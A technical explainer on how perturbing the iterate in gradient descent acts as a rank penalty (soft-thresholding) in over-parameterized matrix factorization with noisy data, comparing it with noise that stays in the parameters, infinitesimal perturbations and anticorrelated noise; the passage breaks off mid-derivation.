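# How injected noise in gradient descent keeps over-parameterized matrix factorization from fitting noise

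## The problem of fitting a low-rank matrix with too many parameters

Low-rank matrix recovery is the task of reconstructing a matrix from imperfect data, given that the matrix has low rank, meaning few linearly independent columns. A low-rank matrix can be described with far fewer numbers than it has entries. For example, a symmetric d×d matrix of rank one has d² entries but takes only about d numbers to describe, because every column is a multiple of the same vector. *A Validation Approach to Over-parameterized Matrix and Image Recovery* (Ding, Qin and colleagues, 2022) lists quantum state tomography, image processing and multi-task regression among the applications.

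For large matrices, the usual method is factorization. The user writes the unknown matrix as a product XXᵀ, where X has d rows and m columns, and fits X by gradient descent, repeatedly moving it a small step in the direction that reduces the fitting error fastest. The user chooses m, called the "search rank", and the product's rank cannot exceed it. Users rarely know the true rank, and setting m below it rules out the right answer, so they tend to set m high, which makes the factorization over-parameterized.

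When the data contain errors, the extra columns can fit them. *Noise Regularizes Over-parameterized Rank One Matrix Recovery, Provably* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) studies this in about the simplest setting where it happens, partly because neural networks are also over-parameterized and are much harder to analyse. The paper compares plain gradient descent, which fits the errors, with a version that evaluates each gradient at a randomly perturbed copy of X and mostly avoids fitting them.

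### The model

The data are a single d×d matrix

Y = Y* + Γ,

where Y* = x\*x\*ᵀ is the unknown rank-one matrix and Γ is observational noise: d² independent random errors, each with mean zero and variance σ². The user looks for a d×d matrix X that makes the loss

F(X) = ¼‖XXᵀ − Y‖²

small. The norm here is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. X has d² parameters where d would do, and nothing in F penalizes a high rank.

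A symmetric matrix stretches space along d perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors. The stretching factors, which can be negative, are its eigenvalues. The rank is the number of nonzero eigenvalues, and Y* has just one, equal to ‖x*‖². A symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues is called positive semidefinite, and XXᵀ always is. For a symmetric matrix, the Frobenius norm is also the square root of the sum of the squared eigenvalues, the spectral norm is the largest absolute eigenvalue, and the nuclear norm is the sum of the absolute eigenvalues. (For a general matrix, singular values replace the absolute eigenvalues.) The nuclear norm of a positive semidefinite matrix equals its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries.

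The symmetric part of Γ has a Frobenius norm of order dσ but a spectral norm of order only √d·σ. With Gaussian errors, d = 30 and σ = 0.1, these norms are roughly 2.2 and 0.8. The Frobenius norm is larger because it combines about thirty noise eigenvalues, none of them large on its own. Liu and colleagues assume that σ is at most a constant divided by d and that the length of x* is at least some fixed constant. For large d, the one true eigenvalue is therefore much larger than every noise eigenvalue, and a person inspecting the eigenvalues could easily tell which one to keep.

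### Where plain gradient descent ends up

Because XXᵀ is symmetric, only the symmetric part of Y, Y_sym = (Y + Yᵀ)/2, affects X. The antisymmetric part adds a constant to the loss. Since X is square, XXᵀ can equal any positive semidefinite matrix, so globally minimizing F means finding the positive semidefinite matrix nearest to Y_sym in Frobenius norm. Higham (1988) solved this problem in *Computing a nearest symmetric positive semidefinite matrix*. The solution keeps the eigenvectors and positive eigenvalues of Y_sym and replaces the negative eigenvalues with zero.

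Gradient descent gets there. One step with step size η is

X ← X − η(XXᵀ − Y_sym)X.

Suppose X starts as α times the identity matrix, where α is the initialization scale. Then X keeps the same eigenvectors as Y_sym, and the matrix update splits into d separate updates of single numbers. For an eigenvalue λ of Y_sym, the corresponding eigenvalue a of X follows a ← a + η(λ − a²)a, so a moves to √λ if λ is positive and shrinks to zero if λ is negative. Chou, Gieshoff and colleagues (2020) proved this convergence for any symmetric target in *Gradient Descent for Deep Matrix Factorization*, provided η is below 1/(4M²), where M² is the larger of α² and the spectral norm of the target. Liu and colleagues instead cite a theorem from Jain, Jin and colleagues (2015), in *Global Convergence of Non-Convex Gradient Descent for Computing Matrix Squareroot*. That theorem requires a target with only positive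 eigenvalues, so it does not cover Y_sym, which has about half its eigenvalues negative.

Changing the starting point does not stop gradient descent from fitting the noise. The gradient vanishes only where XXᵀ keeps a subset of the positive eigenvalues of Y_sym, with their eigenvectors, and omits the rest. If XXᵀ omits a positive eigenvalue λ, then X has a spare direction, and moving X slightly along it towards the missing eigenvector lowers the loss with curvature −λ. Such a point is a strict saddle, meaning that the gradient is zero but the surface curves downward in at least one direction, so a small push is enough to send gradient descent away. X = 0 is a strict saddle, and so is the estimate the user wants, which keeps only the largest eigenvalue. The only stable fit keeps every positive eigenvalue, including those that come from noise.

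Implicit bias is an algorithm's tendency to end at some solutions rather than others without any term in the loss that favours them. In problems with few, error-free measurements, infinitely many matrices fit the data perfectly, and the algorithm's bias determines which one it reaches. In this model only one matrix minimizes the loss, and it is the wrong one, so a helpful bias has to keep X away from the minimum.

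### What the spare parameters cost

As a rule of thumb, each parameter that is free to fit the noise adds about σ² to the total squared error. The total is therefore of order dσ² with d parameters and d²σ² with d² parameters. Averaged over the d² entries of the matrix, the squared error is of order σ²/d in the first case and σ² in the second.

In coordinates where x* points along the first axis, a rank-one model can fit, to leading order, only the noise in the first row and first column of the symmetrized noise matrix. The expected sum of squares of those entries is dσ². Plain gradient descent on the over-parameterized model fits that noise and then the remaining (d−1)×(d−1) block, which contains only noise. The squared eigenvalues of that block sum to about d²σ²/2, and the positive eigenvalues, which account for about half of that sum, or d²σ²/4, stay in the estimate. For large d, the squared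 error of the over-parameterized fit is therefore about d/4 times that of the rank-one fit.

Liu and colleagues ran the comparison at d = 30, with x* a vector of ones, and averaged 20 runs of 10⁸ steps each. The recovery error was about 2 for gradient descent from an ordinary random start and about 0.5 for the perturbed version. The paper gives σ² as 0.1, but this is probably a mistake, because its step size, 0.25σ²/d² = 2.7×10⁻⁶, implies that σ² is about 0.01. The count above is also consistent with the smaller value, since it gives a total squared error for plain gradient descent of about 2.5 at σ² = 0.01 and about 25 at σ² = 0.1.

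The error depends on the search rank in the same way in more general problems, where the data are linear measurements of the matrix. McRae and Zhang (2026), in *Sharp recovery and landscape guarantees for the nonconvex matrix LASSO*, bound the Frobenius error of an unpenalized fit by a multiple of √(r + r\*) times the spectral norm of the noise, where r is the search rank and r\* the true rank. They also construct a case, with every entry observed, in which the error grows at this rate. With r = d and a noise norm of √d·σ, their bound again gives a squared error of order σ² per entry, and with r = 1 it gives order σ²/d.

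Overfitting is not visible in the training loss. Ding and colleagues plotted a run with a full-width factor in which the training loss kept falling, while the distance to the true matrix fell at first and then rose.

### A 2×2 example

Let x* = (1, 0), so that Y* has a 1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere. Let the errors be 0.1 and 0.2 in the first row and −0.2 and 0.3 in the second. Symmetrizing cancels the two off-diagonal errors, so Y_sym is the diagonal matrix with entries 1.1 and 0.3. The second direction contains no signal, so its 0.3 is entirely measurement error.

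| Fitted matrix XXᵀ | Training loss F | Squared distance from Y* |
|---|---|---|
| diag(1, 0), the truth | 0.045 | 0 |
| diag(1.1, 0), best rank-one fit | 0.0425 | 0.01 |
| diag(1.1, 0.3), global minimum | 0.020 | 0.10 |

The global minimum has less than half the loss of the best rank-one fit but ten times the squared error. Starting from 0.1 times the identity with η = 0.1, gradient descent at first enlarges the signal entry of X by about 11 percent a step and the noise entry by about 3 percent, so XXᵀ is close to rank one for a while. But the noise entry keeps growing and eventually settles at √0.3.

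If the last error had been −0.3, the noise entry would have decayed to zero and the fit would have stopped at diag(1.1, 0). With thirty dimensions instead of two, around fifteen noise eigenvalues are positive, and plain gradient descent fits all of them.

### Why the true matrix is no longer a minimum

Even an algorithm that starts near the true matrix Y* can overfit, because Y* may not be a local minimum of the loss. *Can Learning Be Explained By Local Optimality In Robust Low-rank Matrix Recovery?* (Ma and Fattahi, 2023) shows that, for symmetric matrices, no X with XXᵀ = Y* is a global or a local minimum if the search rank exceeds the true rank and at least one observed diagonal entry has a positive error. This holds for the squared loss and for any other loss that sums a fixed power (at least one) of the absolute residuals, even when every entry is observed.

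In the model above, let X satisfy XXᵀ = Y*, and suppose the error in the i-th diagonal entry, Γᵢᵢ, is positive. Because X has more columns than it needs, it can be rotated, without changing XXᵀ, so that one column is zero. Putting a small number γ in row i of that column raises the i-th diagonal entry of XXᵀ by γ² and changes no other entry. The data exceed the truth at that entry, so the loss falls by ½Γᵢᵢγ² − ¼γ⁴, which is positive for small γ. X can therefore be a local minimum of the loss only if all d diagonal errors are zero or negative. With symmetric noise and d = 30, the chance of that is about one in a billion.

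Ma and Fattahi stress that over-estimating the rank is essential to the problem, since with a known rank of one, the truth can remain a global minimum even when gross errors hit a constant share of the entries. The difference is less sharp with the squared loss and noise in every entry, because even the best rank-one fit follows the noise a little, so the truth is not exactly a minimum at the correct rank either. But this adds only σ²/d of squared error per entry. The extra columns add descent directions unrelated to x*, and the number of these directions grows with d.

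When the data are a limited set of linear measurements, Shi and Ma (2026) found in *Over-parameterization Is Neither Robust nor Fragile in Matrix Sensing* that a higher search rank generally makes solutions more sensitive to noise, but that two solutions with the same search rank can differ a good deal in sensitivity. The path the algorithm takes therefore matters too, and some of the remedies work by changing that path.

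### Remedies and what they ask of the user

The standard remedy is to add λ times the nuclear norm to the loss, so that each unit of eigenvalue adds λ to it. McRae and Zhang prove that once λ reaches the spectral norm of the noise, the error bound no longer depends on the search rank. Their guarantee also requires the measurements to preserve the size of low-rank matrices closely enough, which is trivially true when every entry is observed. The penalty is easy to compute in the factorized form because the nuclear norm of XXᵀ equals the sum of the squared entries of X. Choosing λ requires some idea of the noise level σ.

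Two other remedies leave the loss function unchanged. One is to start gradient descent from a tiny X and stop before the training loss reaches its minimum, which works because large eigenvalues emerge before small ones. The user has to choose the initialization scale α and the stopping time. Ding and colleagues used α = 10⁻⁶ in their experiments and chose the stopping time by monitoring the loss on held-out data.

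The other remedy is injected noise, random perturbations that the algorithm adds and that are unrelated to the errors in Y. In Liu and colleagues' version, each step adds a fresh random matrix to X, computes the gradient at the perturbed point and applies it to the unperturbed X. On average, this acts as a penalty. They prove that the error per entry falls to order σ²/d and stays there for many steps. The user must choose the type and size of the noise, the step size η and the number of steps. In their theorem, the noise size and the largest allowed step size both depend on σ, so this method, like the explicit penalty, requires an estimate of the noise level in the data.

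## Why perturbing the iterate acts as a penalty on rank

On average, the perturbed method descends F plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the eigenvalues of XXᵀ. In this model, a short calculation gives the penalty exactly.

### The algorithm

Liu and colleagues start from a matrix X that is bounded and not too close to zero, and repeat four steps:

1. Draw a fresh random d×d matrix W. Each column has length ν and points in an independent, uniformly random direction.
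2. Form the perturbed copy X̃ = X + W.
3. Compute the gradient there: G = (X̃X̃ᵀ − Y_sym)X̃.
4. Update the unperturbed matrix, X ← X − ηG, and discard W.

With W = 0 this is plain gradient descent. A step takes about as much computation as a plain one, since it needs one gradient and one random matrix. W affects X only through G. The perturbation need not be tiny. In the d = 30 experiment, with σ² taken as 0.01, ν² is about 0.22, so the squared entries of W sum to about 6.6, compared with about 30 for X at the solution.

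The smoothed loss F̃(X) is the average of F(X + W) over the random draw of W. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so the average of G is the gradient of F̃ at X. The algorithm therefore minimizes F̃ by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which is gradient descent with a random gradient that is correct on average. All of the randomness comes from W, not from sampling the data as in ordinary SGD. G is a biased estimate of the gradient of F, and this bias produces the penalty.

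### The exact smoothed loss

Let X have d rows and m columns, and let the entries of W be independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero and variance s². Write R = XXᵀ − Y_sym for the residual. Then

(X + W)(X + W)ᵀ − Y_sym = R + (XWᵀ + WXᵀ) + WWᵀ.

F̃ is a quarter of the average squared norm of this sum, plus a constant from the antisymmetric part of Y. Squaring the sum gives three squares and three cross terms:

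- ‖R‖² contains no randomness and gives back F.
- ‖XWᵀ + WXᵀ‖² averages 2(d+1)s²‖X‖². XWᵀ and its transpose contribute ds²‖X‖² each, and the overlap between them adds 2s²‖X‖².
- The cross term between R and WWᵀ averages 2ms²(‖X‖² − tr Y), because the average of WWᵀ is ms² times the identity.
- ‖WWᵀ‖² averages md(m+d+1)s⁴, which does not depend on X.
- The other two cross terms contain an odd number of factors of W. They average to zero because W and −W are equally likely.

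Adding these up and dividing by four gives

F̃(X) = F(X) + ((m+d+1)/2)·s²‖X‖² + constant.

This formula is exact for noise of any size, because F is a polynomial of degree four and the expansion stops there.

Liu and colleagues use columns of fixed length instead of Gaussian entries, but the result still holds because the terms involving X depend only on averages of products of two entries of W. In a random column of length ν, each entry has mean square ν²/d and different entries are uncorrelated. Setting s² = ν²/d and m = d makes the coefficient of ‖X‖² equal to ((2d+1)/(2d))ν².

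The same number appears in their proofs. They scale x\* to length one and split X into a part along x\* and an orthogonal part E, which ideally is zero. Their first lemma bounds the inner product between E and the averaged gradient of E from below by

((2d+1)ν²/d − ‖Γ_sym‖₂)·‖E‖² − ¼‖Γ_sym x\*‖²,

where Γ_sym is the symmetrized noise and ‖·‖₂ the spectral norm. The gradient of ‖X‖² is 2X, so the penalty contributes exactly (2d+1)ν²/d to the first bracket. The bracket compares this inward pull with the strongest outward push the noise can exert. The last term comes from noise that links x\* to other directions, which tilts even the best rank-one fit a little.

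### Why weak directions vanish

‖X‖² is the trace of XXᵀ, and so its nuclear norm. Let

τ = (m+d+1)s², which is (2 + 1/d)ν² for Liu and colleagues' noise.

Completing the square in the formula for F̃ gives

F̃(X) = ¼‖XXᵀ − (Y_sym − τI)‖² + constant,

where I is the identity matrix. Perturbing the iterate therefore has the same average effect as subtracting τ from every diagonal entry of the data and running plain gradient descent on the result. The subtraction lowers every eigenvalue of Y_sym by τ and leaves the eigenvectors alone. By Higham's theorem, the minimizer keeps the positive eigenvalues of the shifted matrix and sets the rest to zero. Each eigenvalue λ of Y_sym becomes λ − τ if λ exceeds τ, and zero otherwise. This operation is called soft-thresholding.

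A squared penalty does not usually set anything to zero. In linear regression, for instance, it shrinks all the coefficients and eliminates none. It works differently here because the model is quadratic in X. When X and Y_sym share eigenvectors, the penalty adds one term to the update of each eigenvalue a of X, which on average becomes

a ← a + η(λ − τ − a²)a.

The data push a outward by ηλa and the penalty pulls it inward by ητa. Both are proportional to a, so which one is stronger does not depend on the size of a. If λ is below τ, the penalty is stronger at every size and a shrinks towards zero. If λ is above τ, a small a grows by a factor of about 1 + η(λ − τ) per step. The a² term slows the growth as a gets larger, until a settles where a² = λ − τ.

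A large enough penalty also removes the descent directions that Ma and Fattahi found at the true matrix. A small entry γ in row i of an empty column still lowers F by about ½Γᵢᵢγ², but it adds ½τγ² to the penalty, so it no longer lowers the sum of the two once τ exceeds Γᵢᵢ. To rule out descent in every such direction, τ must exceed the largest eigenvalue of the noise.

In the 2×2 example, Y_sym has a signal eigenvalue of 1.1 and a noise eigenvalue of 0.3. With ν² = 0.14, the threshold τ is 0.35, so the penalty is 0.175 times the trace.

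| Fitted matrix XXᵀ | Training loss F | Penalty | Sum | Squared distance from Y* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| diag(1, 0), the truth | 0.045 | 0.175 | 0.220 | 0 |
| diag(1.1, 0), best rank-one fit | 0.0425 | 0.1925 | 0.235 | 0.01 |
| diag(1.1, 0.3), minimum of F | 0.020 | 0.245 | 0.265 | 0.10 |
| diag(0.75, 0), minimum of the sum | 0.073 | 0.131 | 0.204 | 0.0625 |

The minimizer of the sum has the right rank, but its signal eigenvalue is only 0.75 because soft-thresholding subtracts τ from signal as well as noise. In two dimensions, this bias cancels much of the gain from reducing noise. The net benefit is greater in larger matrices, because the bias occurs once per signal eigenvalue while the gain accumulates over about d/2 positive noise eigenvalues.

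The same shrinkage appears in Liu and colleagues' proof. The squared length of the signal part of X moves towards 1 − (2d+1)ν²/d + x\*ᵀΓ_sym x\*, which is τ less than the value of Y_sym in the direction of x\*.

The formula also roughly predicts their experiment. At d = 30 and σ² = 0.01, τ is about 0.45 and the largest noise eigenvalue is about 0.8. Four or five noise eigenvalues should therefore survive, each reduced by 0.45. They add about 0.1 to the total squared error, the shrinkage of the signal adds about 0.2, and noise that even a rank-one fit would absorb adds about 0.3. The total of 0.6 is close to the error of about 0.5 that they measured. (Their theorem assumes a larger ν, for which τ exceeds every noise eigenvalue.)

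### Why wider factorizations pay more

At fixed s, the threshold (m+d+1)s² rises with the number of columns, m. WWᵀ is a sum of m matrices, one per column of W, and each adds s² on average in every direction. The perturbed product therefore exceeds XXᵀ by ms² on average in every direction, and the loss is lowest when XXᵀ shrinks to compensate. Noise in an empty column of X adds as much to this excess as noise in a column that carries signal. The remaining (d+1)s² comes from XWᵀ + WXᵀ, whose typical size is proportional to that of X.

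With d = 30 and s = 0.1, the threshold is 0.32 for one column, 0.61 for 30 columns and 3.31 for 300. A signal eigenvalue of 2 would therefore survive with 30 columns and disappear with 300, even though columns beyond the thirtieth do not enlarge the set of matrices that XXᵀ can equal. To hold the threshold fixed as m grows, s² must shrink in proportion to 1/(m+d+1). Fixing the column length ν does not achieve this, because it sets s² = ν²/d regardless of m.

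### The general version: a penalty on average curvature

For other losses the smoothed loss rarely has such a simple form, but for small noise there is a general approximation. Let f be a smooth loss with parameter vector w, and let ε be a random perturbation whose entries are uncorrelated, with mean zero and variance s². To second order,

f(w + ε) ≈ f(w) + ε·∇f(w) + ½εᵀHε,

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of f at w. The linear term averages to zero. In the quadratic term only the diagonal of H survives, since different entries of ε are uncorrelated. The average is f(w) + (s²/2)·tr H.

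*Anticorrelated Noise Injection for Improved Generalization* (Orvieto, Kersting et al., 2022) derives this expansion for a method closely related to iterate perturbation. *Zeroth-Order Optimization Finds Flat Minima* (Zhang, Li et al., 2025) derives it for a method that estimates the slope by comparing the loss at w + ε and w − ε, without computing a gradient. That method also minimizes a smoothed loss on average, so it has the same penalty.

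The trace of the Hessian is the sum of the loss's curvatures along each parameter, and dividing it by the number of parameters gives the average curvature over all directions. *Flatness-Aware Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (2025) uses the trace in this sense. At a minimum, adding independent zero-mean noise with standard deviation s to every parameter raises the loss by roughly (s²/2)·tr H on average, so a small trace means a flat minimum.

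Many researchers expect flat minima to do better on new data. One argument uses PAC-Bayes bounds, which limit the error of a randomly perturbed model on new data. These bounds include the rise in training loss that the perturbation causes, so a smaller trace tightens them. Orvieto and colleagues acknowledge that the link between flatness and good performance is contested. Some sharp minima also perform well, and rewriting the same model in different parameters can change how flat a minimum looks.

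For matrix factorization the trace has a concrete meaning. The Hessian of F has trace

tr H = (m+d+1)‖X‖² − m·tr Y,

so (s²/2)·tr H reproduces the exact penalty, up to a constant. Low curvature here means small X, and therefore a small nuclear norm. The correspondence extends to rectangular matrices written as a product LRᵀ of two factors. When every entry is observed without error, the flattest exact fits are also those with the smallest factors, as Ding, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues (2022), in *Flat minima generalize for low-rank matrix recovery*, proved. With more than two factors, the trace at an exact fit behaves approximately like a power of the nuclear norm, according to *The Inductive Bias of Flatness Regularization for Deep Matrix Factorization* (2023).

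For most losses the expansion is only approximate. Orvieto and colleagues proved that, with random perturbations of ±s in each coordinate and suitably small steps, the average squared gradient of the penalized loss falls to a small tolerance plus an error of order s³. The guarantee is therefore most informative when s is small.

When the data are noisy, it is misleading to describe the estimate the user wants as flat. The trace is lowest at X = 0, where it equals −m·tr Y, but X = 0 does not fit the data. The soft-thresholded estimate is a compromise between F and the trace, and it is not a minimum of F.

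### Fixed noise and vanishing noise

Injected noise can move the solution away from the training minimum, and it can also select among several training minima. A small example from Zhang and colleagues shows both effects. The parameters are two vectors y and z, and the loss is ½(yᵀz − 1)². Any pair with yᵀz = 1 fits perfectly, so there are infinitely many minima. The trace of the Hessian at such a pair is ‖y‖² + ‖z‖², which is smallest when y and z are equal. Averaging over independent noise of variance s² in every entry gives the smoothed loss

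½(yᵀz − 1)² + (s²/2)(‖y‖² + ‖z‖²) + constant.

If s is below 1, the minimizers of the loss averaged over the perturbations have y = z and yᵀz = 1 − s². As s shrinks to zero, yᵀz approaches 1, so the minimizers approach minima of the training loss. They still satisfy y = z, because this equality holds for every positive s.

Selection takes longer when the noise is weaker. In the limit of small steps, the average of the imbalance ‖y‖² − ‖z‖² decays at a rate of 2s², so it halves after about 35/η steps when s = 0.1 and about 3,500/η steps when s = 0.01. Without noise, the imbalance never changes. In a run with vectors of length 100, Zhang and colleagues found that plain gradient descent left the trace almost unchanged, as did their method when the noise approached zero. Larger noise lowered the trace more but left a larger error in the loss.

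In *Explicit Regularization in Overparametrized Models via Noise Injection* (2023), Orvieto, Kersting and colleagues showed that when a model is rich enough to fit the data exactly, the predictions of the minimizer of the smoothed loss approach those of an exact fit as the noise vanishes. The limit should be the exact fit with the smallest curvature term. *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (2021) analyses a related limit, in which the step size goes to zero and SGD drifts along a connected set of minima.

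Choosing the flattest exact fit is useful when the data are noiseless but incomplete. Ding, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues proved that this fit equals the true matrix with high probability when the number of random linear measurements is proportional to the rank times the dimension.

A preference for flat minima cannot help in Liu and colleagues' problem. The training minima there all give the same XXᵀ and differ only by a rotation of X, which changes neither ‖X‖² nor the trace of the Hessian, so they are all equally flat, and they all overfit. *On the Loss Landscape Geometry of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization* (2026) describes a similar result for a different model, a product of several numbers with a penalty on their size, where the global minima are almost always equally flat.

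When the data are noisy, the injected noise therefore needs a fixed strength, large enough to move the solution off the training minimum. As ν shrinks to zero, so does τ, and the noise eigenvalues reappear in the estimate one by one until it equals that of plain gradient descent.

Ding, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues met the same difficulty when they extended their theory to noisy measurements. With every entry observed and no limit on the rank, the only exact fit is the noisy matrix itself. They therefore looked for the flattest point among those whose residual is no larger than the norm of the noise. For n random measurements of a d₁×d₂ matrix of rank r, this gives a Frobenius error of the best possible order, σ√(r(d₁+d₂)/n). In their simulations with 25×25 matrices, the results were hard to distinguish from those of nuclear-norm minimization. Their method also requires knowing the size of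 the observational noise.

The two cases also give different penalties. The second-order term in the smoothed loss has one part that measures how strongly the predictions respond to the parameters and another that is proportional to the residual. Orvieto and colleagues' 2023 result drops the residual part, which is justified when the fit becomes exact as the noise vanishes. In Liu and colleagues' model the residual stays large, and the residual part contributes the m in m+d+1. Dropping it would give a threshold of (d+1)s², about half the true value of (2d+1)s².

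### Is the effect implicit?

Liu and colleagues call the effect implicit regularization because F itself contains no penalty. Wei, Kakade and Ma (2020) use "implicit" more narrowly in *The Implicit and Explicit Regularization Effects of Dropout*. Dropout randomly switches off units of a neural network at each training step. They call the resulting change in the average training objective explicit, and reserve "implicit" for effects that leave the objective unchanged. By that definition, the penalty on ‖X‖² is explicit. Orvieto and colleagues also use "explicit" in the title of their 2023 paper.

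Wei and colleagues tested this distinction by averaging the loss over several draws of the dropout noise at each step, which keeps the objective the same but makes the updates less random. Their language models then did worse on validation text, and adding suitable random noise back to the updates restored the performance, so the randomness in dropout matters in its own right. But even with 32 draws per step, the networks overfitted less than networks trained without dropout, so the explicit part helped as well.

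For matrix recovery, the same test would average G over many draws of W. As the number of draws grows, this approaches plain gradient descent on F plus the penalty. The soft-thresholding formula describes exactly that limit, and its prediction of 0.6 for the d = 30 experiment is close to the measured 0.5. Most of the benefit there probably comes from the penalty, which is more accurately called "explicit".

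Randomness has a separate role at saddle points. The gradient of the smoothed loss is zero at X = 0, so gradient descent on that loss would never leave. A single random gradient there is (WWᵀ − Y_sym)W, which is almost never zero, so the perturbed algorithm moves away immediately. This effect is implicit even in the narrow sense.

Anyone who knows the penalty's formula could add the penalty to F directly and skip the random draws. Perturbation is more useful when the trace of the Hessian has no simple expression, because the algorithm only needs gradients at perturbed points.

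## Where to inject the noise

Liu and colleagues take the gradient at a perturbed copy of X and then discard the perturbation. Noise can also come from perturbing X itself after each step, perturbing the training targets, or randomly choosing which data to use at each step. Noise that stays in X doesn't penalize rank, and it adds error. If the algorithm removes the same noise one step later, the penalty from the previous section applies again.

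### Noise that stays in the parameters

After-step noise gives the update

X ← X − η(XXᵀ − Y_sym)X + ξ,

where ξ is a fresh matrix of independent entries with mean zero and standard deviation s. Most papers call this "perturbed gradient descent", which is also Liu and colleagues' name for iterate perturbation, so two methods with nearly opposite effects share a name.

Averaged over ξ, the step equals a plain gradient step, so the noise doesn't pull X towards zero. But it does change XXᵀ on average. If A is the matrix after the gradient step, (A + ξ)(A + ξ)ᵀ has mean AAᵀ + ms²I, so the noise in each step adds ms² to every eigenvalue of XXᵀ on average, including those that should be zero. *Why bigger is not always better* (2019) describes the same effect as a reward in the objective. On average, the noise moves XXᵀ as if the objective contained an extra reward proportional to m·log det(XXᵀ),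 which falls to minus infinity as any eigenvalue approaches zero.

For small steps, the update approximates Langevin dynamics, a model of a particle that slides downhill while random collisions jostle it. In the long run, X follows a probability density proportional to exp(−F(X)/T), where T = s²/(2η) is the temperature. This density is higher where the loss is lower, and it is the same for all matrices X with the same loss.

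A preference appears when the density is rewritten in terms of Z = XXᵀ, because some matrices Z correspond to more matrices X than others. The simplest case is d = 1, where X is a row of m numbers and Z is its squared length. The volume of a thin shell at radius r grows like rᵐ⁻¹, so in terms of Z = r² the density gains a factor Z^((m−2)/2). For general d, with m at least d, the density of Z is proportional to

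exp(−F/T) · det(Z)^((m−d−1)/2).

The determinant is the product of the eigenvalues, so for m above d + 1 the second factor is zero at every matrix of less than full rank. With d = 30 and m = 300, the exponent is 134.5, and halving one eigenvalue divides the factor by about 10⁴⁰. For a square X, the exponent is −½, which mildly favours singular matrices, but this does not help much because the noise still inflates most of the eigenvalues.

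Integration by parts gives the size of that inflation. Under the density exp(−F/T), the average of tr(Z² − Y_sym Z) is exactly Tdm, so each of the dm parameters contributes T. If the data are all zero, the average of ‖Z‖² is Tdm, although the correct answer is Z = 0. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, with σ² taken as 0.01, s² is about 0.0073 and η is about 2.8×10⁻⁶. Leaving the perturbations in X would therefore give a temperature of about 1,300, and XXᵀ would typically have a Frobenius norm of about 1,100, compared with 30 for the true matrix.

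Lowering the temperature does not solve the problem, because as T approaches zero, the density concentrates on the global minimum of F, which fits the observational noise. At higher temperatures, the injected noise adds its own error, which grows with the number of columns.

The result is different when the factorization has two separate factors. *Renormalized Entropy from Symmetries* (Portilheiro, Liebana and colleagues, 2026) studies Langevin dynamics for a product UVᵀ of square matrices. Multiplying U by an invertible matrix and compensating in V leaves UVᵀ unchanged, so the parameters can drift to infinity along a set of perfect fits, and no stationary density for U and V exists. The paper therefore adds a small penalty on the squared size of the parameters and lets its strength go to zero. In that limit, the density of UVᵀ favours matrices for which roughly the smallest half of the singular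 values have a small product.

This is a preference for low rank that does not depend on the data. When Portilheiro and colleagues simulated the unpenalized dynamics with the 4×4 identity as the target, the smaller singular values were skewed towards zero, although the target has full rank. In a small network of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, the same kind of noise gradually switched off neurons until the network output zero for every input, while its loss rose.

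### Why one spare column is enough to cause failure

Ma, Liang and Fattahi (2025), in *Implicit Regularization of Infinitesimally-perturbed Gradient Descent Toward Low-dimensional Solutions*, tested a baseline algorithm that adds noise after a step only when the gradient is small, which may mean that the iterate is near a strict saddle. The task was matrix sensing, the recovery of a matrix from linear measurements, with a 20×20 positive semidefinite target of rank three. The algorithm converged to the target at a steady exponential rate when the search rank was three, but with a search rank of four it settled on a matrix of rank higher than three, with a large error.

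This happens because gradient descent corrects errors in a spare column slowly. Suppose every entry is observed without error and three columns already fit the target. A fourth column of length c, perpendicular to the others, adds only c⁴/4 to the loss, so its gradient is c³. With c = 0.1 and a step size of 0.1, one step shortens this column by 0.1 percent, whereas it shrinks an error in the length of a column that carries an eigenvalue of 1 by about 20 percent. Noise added to the signal columns therefore dies out quickly, while noise added to the spare column accumulates.

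To reach a gradient tolerance of ε, the standard analysis uses kicks of size proportional to ε and may need about ε^(−3/2) of them. Ma and colleagues estimate that together these kicks can push X away from the low-rank matrices by an amount proportional to ε^(−1/2), which grows as ε shrinks.

### Infinitesimal perturbations

Ma and colleagues solve this by making the kicks extremely small. Their method, infinitesimally perturbed gradient descent (IPGD), works as follows:

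1. Take plain gradient steps while the gradient is large.
2. When the gradient becomes small, and enough steps have passed since the last kick, add a random perturbation drawn from a ball of radius γ.
3. Continue with plain gradient steps for a fixed waiting time.
4. If the loss has not fallen by a set amount by then, return the point from before the kick. Otherwise carry on.

A tiny perturbation is enough to escape a strict saddle because the saddle amplifies it. Along a direction with curvature −λ, a displacement grows by a factor of about 1 + ηλ per step, so the escape time depends on the perturbation radius γ only through the logarithm of 1/γ. Reducing γ from 10⁻³ to 10⁻¹⁵ makes the escape about five times as long. The general bound on the number of steps grows with the fourth power of that logarithm. In simulations that also covered sparse recovery and matrix completion (filling in missing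 entries), a radius of 10⁻¹⁵ was enough, which is close to the rounding error of double-precision arithmetic.

Small kicks protect the low rank only if the gradient steps do not amplify them in the wrong directions. To measure this, Ma and colleagues split the iterate into its nearest low-rank point and a remainder. They then compute the curvature of the loss at the low-rank point, along the direction of the remainder. Let p be the contribution of the upward-curving directions and q the size of the contribution of the downward-curving ones. The deviation rate is

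r = 3q − p,

and one step multiplies the length of the remainder by at most 1 + ηr/2, plus a correction that vanishes with the remainder. When r is negative, the remainder shrinks. Their convergence theorem requires r to be at most of order 1/(ηN) for a run of N steps, and it requires a starting point very close to the low-rank set. X = 0 satisfies the second condition.

With observational noise, the first condition limits how long the run can be. At the best rank-one fit, a spare column pointing along a noise eigenvector with eigenvalue λ > 0 has curvature −λ, so r = 3λ and the remainder can grow. In the 2×2 example, with η = 0.1 and both entries of X starting at 10⁻¹⁵, the signal entry gets close to its final value after about 350 steps. The noise entry stays below 0.1 until about step 1,100 and then rises to √0.3.

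IPGD uses noise only to leave saddle points. The low rank comes from the starting point and lasts only for a limited time if the data contain errors.

### Anticorrelated noise

Orvieto and colleagues, in their 2022 paper, kept the noise in the parameters for one step and then took it out. For parameters w and a loss L, the update is

wₙ₊₁ = wₙ − η∇L(wₙ) + ξₙ₊₁ − ξₙ.

Anti-PGD adds a new perturbation at each step and subtracts the previous one. Successive changes therefore have a correlation of −½, and the method is named for this anticorrelation.

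To see what it does, subtract the current perturbation and follow zₙ = wₙ − ξₙ instead of wₙ:

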